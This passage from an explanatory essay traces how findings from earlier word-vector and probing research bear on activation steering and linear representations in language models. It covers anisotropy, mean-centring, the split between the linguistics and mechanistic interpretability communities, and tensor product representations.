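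If this second argument is right, some of the linearity comes from the loss function and gradient descent. That part of the linearity would not be evidence of a regularity in word counts, or that the model has formed a concept in any richer sense. The argument would also explain why very different models show similar linear structure. The paper reports that some of its predictions hold in LLaMA-2, but both arguments apply only to the last layer.

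Evidence from earlier layers does point to co-occurrence counts as a source of the geometry. In a 2025 experiment by Merullo and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations of relations whose words often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not of relations whose words occur together less often, such as company and chief executive. Word2vec shows a similar contrast between capitals and currencies.

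Word counts can't fully explain activations, however, because a word's overall counts are the same in every text. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model prompts whose context made clear that "May" was a month, the months' arrangement became more circular from layer to layer. In sentiment experiments by Tigges and colleagues, a negated word's score changed sign between early and late layers. A model may get the axis from word statistics and still have to compute where a particular text falls on it.

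*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar separation during training. It measures how much better a model predicts a word when a matching token for the environment appears earlier in the text. At first, this benefit tracked how often the two tokens had occurred together in the training data, but later improvements diverged from those counts. The result concerns predictions rather than directions, but it suggests that simple counts may explain a model's early learning better than its final state.

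### Frequency and the narrow cone

A word's frequency also affects its vector, though frequency has little to do with meaning. The two theories of analogy make opposite predictions about this effect. In Arora and colleagues' formula, a word's log probability rises with the squared length of its vector, so common words have longer vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the chance of a word occurring near itself is the same for all words, and their equations then give rare words longer vectors. The sum of two word vectors therefore lies closer to the rarer word's vector. For example, the sum for "the apple" lies closer to "apple" than to "the", as one would want. Both theories predict parallelograms, so success on analogies can't show which is right.

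Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but it is still affected by uneven directions. Mimno and Thompson reported in 2017 that skip-gram's word vectors crowd into a narrow cone and that its context vectors point the opposite way. This crowding, called anisotropy, depended on the ratio of real to random pairs in training, possibly because of a term in Levy and Goldberg's equation. With 15 random words per real pair, that term subtracts $\log 15 \approx 2.7$ from every dot product between a word and a context. Pointing the two groups of vectors away from each other is an easy way to lower all the products at once. Mimno and Thompson's finding conflicts with the even spread that Arora and colleagues assume. It is also hard to reconcile with the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues, which requires each word's two vectors to point the same way.

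A shared component that puts word vectors in a cone raises their cosine similarities but doesn't change the offsets between them. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 3 to the third coordinate of each raises it to 0.9, but their difference is still (1, −1, 0). This is one reason the offset between two words can be more informative than their similarity.

Contextual models have stronger cones. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found that in the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this kind of similarity to a few "rogue" dimensions, often only one to three, with very large values. A simple calculation shows how little it takes. If an activation has 767 coordinates of typical size 1 and one that is always near 50, two otherwise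 unrelated activations have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{50^2}{50^2 + 767} \approx 0.77$$

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity are not the ones that matter most for the model's behaviour. Two activations or concept vectors may therefore have a high similarity mainly because of dimensions that barely affect what the model does.

### Subtracting the mean, twice

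Mu and Viswanath proposed the first remedy in 2018, for word vectors. They subtracted the average vector from every word's vector and then removed the top few principal components, about three for a 300-dimensional embedding. Those components partly encoded word frequency. Removing them improved results on word similarity and several other tasks, so high-variance directions were not necessarily the meaningful ones. For transformers, Timkey and van Schijndel suggested standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

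Mean subtraction returned in steering in 2023, when Jorgensen and colleagues introduced mean-centring. They wanted to build steering vectors for properties with no obvious opposite, such as the genre of a story. The average activation over fantasy stories contains whatever is specific to fantasy, but also the large component that nearly all activations share. Adding this average would push the model mostly along the shared component. They therefore subtracted the average activation over a broad sample of text. Writing $m$ for the shared part and $t$ for the part specific to the genre,

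$$(m + t) - m = t$$

This is the usual difference of means, with ordinary text as the negative examples. Contrast pairs had been making the same correction all along.

If the two groups differ in word frequency, that difference stays in the vector, as any other mismatch does. A rogue dimension cancels if its value is the same in every text, but if the value varies, a vector built from a few pairs could consist largely of that variation.

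A stronger correction is whitening, which subtracts the mean and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Nava and Wyart whitened Gemma's output vectors to reduce anisotropy, and the causal inner product of Park and colleagues applies the same rescaling. But whitening can itself create geometric structure. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that it can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. When there are as many linearly independent vectors as dimensions, rescaling without subtracting the mean makes them all exactly perpendicular, regardless of what they represent. Nava and Wyart therefore repeated their analysis on unwhitened vectors and reached similar conclusions.

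## Were the early findings forgotten?

Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average from word vectors in 2018, and Jorgensen and colleagues did the same for steering vectors in 2023. The later group may have known about the earlier work or solved the problem independently. Researchers can apply an early finding to new models, know about it but not run the relevant test, find it again independently, which is the only case that counts as rediscovery, or justifiably drop it because it doesn't apply.

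### What became of particular findings

Concept erasure is the best example of a criticism that researchers carried over. After Gonen and Goldberg found gender information in debiased word vectors, they helped develop iterative nullspace projection. Elazar and colleagues then applied it to BERT, and *LEACE* improved on it. Zou and colleagues cite *LEACE* in the first version of their paper. Turning the criticism into a method probably helped, since people can use a method without knowing the argument behind it.

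The same paper leaves a known finding untested. Zou and colleagues cited the 2016 work on gender bias in word vectors and built their own bias vector from pairs of statements that did or didn't fit a racial stereotype. They subtracted it while LLaMA-2-Chat described patients with the disease sarcoidosis. The share of descriptions that mentioned a woman fell from 97% to 55%, and the share that mentioned a Black woman fell from 60% to 13%. The vector also stopped the model from making a biased assumption about gender and occupation, so they concluded that it captured a more unified representation of bias.

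Counting what the model writes is a better test than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used, which measured the direction they had just removed. But these counts cover only explicit mentions. Gonen and Goldberg's results are a reason to also check whether other details of each description, such as the patient's job, still follow the stereotype.

Subramani and colleagues came close to an early finding about word frequency. They tested whether the cosine similarity of two sentences' steering vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were, and found a correlation of 0.51. Plain averages of GloVe word vectors reached 0.40. Two older methods, which give common words less weight and remove components that many sentences share, reached about 0.72 with GloVe. Subramani and colleagues treated these methods as competitors designed for the task and did not apply the same corrections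 to their own vectors, although doing so might have improved their result.

Researchers rediscovered other findings without any visible link to the earlier work. They found again that single contrast pairs are noisy, and they again encountered dead units, which Subramanian and colleagues had struggled with in 2017.

Some cases are hard to classify. Turner and colleagues showed the most compelling of three outputs for each steering vector, and left out one of twelve vectors because its outputs were unimpressive. Nissim and colleagues had warned that choosing among several answers can make almost any claim about word vectors look true. Turner and colleagues may not have known of this warning, but they described their selection openly and published all three outputs for each example, which answers much of the objection.

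Other early findings don't apply to activation steering. A word vector mixes a word's senses in proportion to how common they are, but an activation depends on the current text. Critics of analogy tests also objected that the words in the question were excluded from the possible answers. That objection matters for activations only when someone runs analogies on them, because a steered model writing freely has no such words to exclude.

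### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the lost knowledge to a lack of contact between two groups of researchers. The older group, mainly computational linguists, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, on analysing neural networks that process language. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL added a track on the subject to its main conference.

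The newer group first studied image models. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. A senior colleague at Google had dismissed all interpretability research because of such maps. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. By then, linguists had spent about five years probing language models, studying their geometry and intervening on their neurons.

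Many who joined the newer group came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because the results might help others build more dangerous systems. The reading lists on language models in popular tutorials and guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss the earlier debates about word vectors and probes.

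In 2023 and 2024, members of the older group complained in public. Yoav Artzi thought one newly reported ability was probably "not new" and compared it to an example in a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in a post about an autoencoder had already appeared in earlier papers. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson found it exciting and worrying to watch the newer group rediscover curved shapes in models' representations.

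Saphra and Wiegreffe are partly participants in this dispute. Both worked on language model interpretability before the two groups met, and they cite their own papers as part of the older tradition. Their account is well informed, but they assign papers to a group mainly by the lead authors' background and professional contacts. Two papers with identical methods can therefore end up in different groups, which makes it hard to test whether the groups really worked differently.

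Saphra and Wiegreffe don't put all the blame on the newcomers, who may have mistaken the linguists' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many linguists didn't know about them. They also credit the newcomers with advances. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, while the newcomers explained how pairs of heads work together and more often used interventions to confirm their claims about attention.

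### What the first steering papers cite

If steering researchers had missed the older literature, we would expect gaps in their references. The table shows which of five early works each of four steering papers cites: the 2013 analogies, Linzen's criticism of them, Gonen and Goldberg on debiasing, Hewitt and Liang on probes, and Arora and colleagues on word senses.

| Steering paper | Version | Analogies | Linzen | Gonen and Goldberg | Hewitt and Liang | Word senses |
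|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | 2022 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Turner and colleagues | Later revision, with a new title | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Later revision | No | No | No | No | No |
| Zou and colleagues | First version, related-work section | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Two of the four cite the analogies, and none cites any of the other four works. This fits the complaint that people remembered the famous result but forgot the criticism of it. But a missing citation doesn't prove that someone was unaware of a paper. Authors have limited space, and they may cite a survey instead of the papers it covers or leave out an objection they know about but think irrelevant.

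The same reference lists include other papers that could have led readers to the early findings. Li and colleagues cite Yonatan Belinkov's survey of probing, which has "shortcomings" in its title and discusses the need for controls. Subramani and colleagues cite *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which reported the narrow cone, though they cite it for a different point.

Citing a paper also doesn't prove that a writer has dealt with its argument. Belinkov complained that Zou and colleagues had ignored earlier research, but the reference list in the first version of their paper includes both his survey and the work by Elazar and colleagues on removing properties from BERT. Presumably he wanted them to compare their methods with earlier ones. In later versions, they added citations on probing to the related-work section.

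Subramani and colleagues fit the story of two communities least well. They published in an ACL venue, where reviewers would probably know the older work, yet they cite none of the five. They studied how to control generated text, and most of their references come from that field. So part of the gap is between research topics within the older community.

### Rediscovery before steering

The word2vec papers had drawn the same complaint. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, called the program "not the first, last or best" treatment of word vectors and analogies. He noted that the original papers cite little from before 2000, although linguists had written about meaning and context since the 1950s and computer scientists had used vector spaces since the 1970s. The older work also included pointwise mutual information, a measure of word association that Church helped introduce in 1990 and that underlies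 word2vec's vectors.

So Church, like Saphra and Wiegreffe, had a personal stake. But Church's explanation was about incentives rather than ignorance of the older work. Word2vec was simple and anyone could download it. Its analogies worked well enough to attract students but left them room for improvement. On this account, the most cited paper on a subject is often the most accessible one, and older papers are cited less even if everybody knows they exist.

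Church also found a flaw in the Google analogy test that later researchers could easily have missed. Every word in the test appears in at least two positions, so a program needs to search only 905 words instead of 300,000. The third word of a question also determines the answer 85% of the time. Church wrote a program that used such patterns to answer 98.7% of the questions without really solving analogies. Word2vec's first answer was right on 1% of 190 harder questions adapted from American college entrance exams.

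Feucht and colleagues took a similar shortcut in 2025 by restricting their search. This doesn't undermine their main result, because they compared two treatments of the same activations under the same rule.

Probing is a different kind of precedent, because several groups had the same idea but nobody had forgotten an earlier finding. Klubička and Kelleher list four groups of language researchers who proposed it around 2016, "seemingly independently". One group tested whether sentence vectors contained evidence of how words combine, and another tested whether translation models learned grammar. Alain and Bengio proposed it for image classifiers in the same year. The groups used different names for it, including "diagnostic classifier" and "auxiliary prediction task", which made it harder to notice that they had the same idea. Once networks produced vectors that people couldn't read, training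 a simple classifier on them was an obvious thing to try. The same may be true of subtracting the activations of two prompts.

### A new name

A new name can also disconnect a subject from earlier work on it. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers through December 2025 that contained the phrase "linear representation hypothesis".

| Year | New papers |
|---|---|
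| 1976, 2001 and 2007 | 1 each |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 149 |
| 2025 | 447 |

The three earliest papers are about other subjects. The one from 1976, for example, is about whether people picture numbers along a line. Nearly three quarters of the papers date from 2025, so most of this literature was about a year old at the time of the count.

These figures measure the spread of a phrase, not of an idea. Mikolov and colleagues described shared offsets in 2013 without using the phrase, and their critics didn't use it either, so a search for it finds almost nothing relevant from before 2022. The increase also partly reflects the growth of language model research in general.

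### Fillers and roles

Some recent work deliberately reconnects the two literatures. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, return to tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. They start from a weakness of the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is just a sum of concept vectors, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" are represented by the same sum.

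Smolensky's solution was to bind each word, called a filler, to its position in the structure, called a role:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the filler vector $f_i$ by every entry of the role vector $r_i$, which gives a table of numbers. Let "actor" and "subject" both be (1, 0), and "chef" and "object" both be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, the two sentences become

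$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the order of the words is no longer lost. Multiplying the first table by the subject vector gives (1, 0), which is "actor". This step is linear, so a linear probe can perform it.

The offset rule follows too. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject adds

$$(f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}$$

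whatever the object is. But making the same replacement in the object position adds a different vector, which in this example is at right angles to the first. If models store sentences this way, a single change of word has a consistent direction only within one role. A steering vector built from subjects might then do little for objects.

Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to sentences in which one person does something to another, such as seeing them. The fit explained more than 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and more than 60% in three language models. They then used the fitted vectors to construct analogies, probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches, which mostly performed about as well as the usual versions. They also let the program return the input sentences in their analogy test, citing earlier concerns about this choice. Linzen had shown in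 2016 how much analogy results depend on whether the inputs can be returned.

The evidence is still narrow. All the sentences had the same three-part structure, and Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles themselves. A separate direction for every word in every position would also fit such sentences, which is just the ordinary linear hypothesis with more features. But in a small further experiment, the fitted representations also worked for combinations of word and position left out of the training data, which separate directions would give no reason to expect.

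### Other explanations for the gaps

The two communities published in different venues, which explains some of the missing knowledge. A forum post doesn't have to pass reviewers who ask about related work. Until 2024, the ACL also restricted when authors could post drafts online, which added to the separation by discouraging people used to sharing results immediately. But venue can't explain the missing citations in Subramani and colleagues' paper, which was published at ACL.

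The influence of computer vision is easier to trace. In their history of methods for locating concepts, Zou and colleagues describe the earlier work as mostly about vision models and then move on to large language models, skipping the years in which linguists probed smaller language models. Turner and colleagues also begin their account of related work with image generators and mention word vectors second. Both groups knew that their ideas had a history, but they were most familiar with the part that came from computer vision.

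The object of study had also changed. Someone trying to make a chat model more truthful in 2023 had little reason to look up Linzen's 2016 paper on word analogies. They had more reason to cite Hewitt and Liang, who had tested the same kind of probe on the same kind of activation, but the omission didn't always matter. Li and colleagues used their probes mainly to choose which attention heads to change, and judged the result by the model's answers. If a probe had merely memorised its training labels, they would probably have chosen a worse head and seen a smaller improvement.
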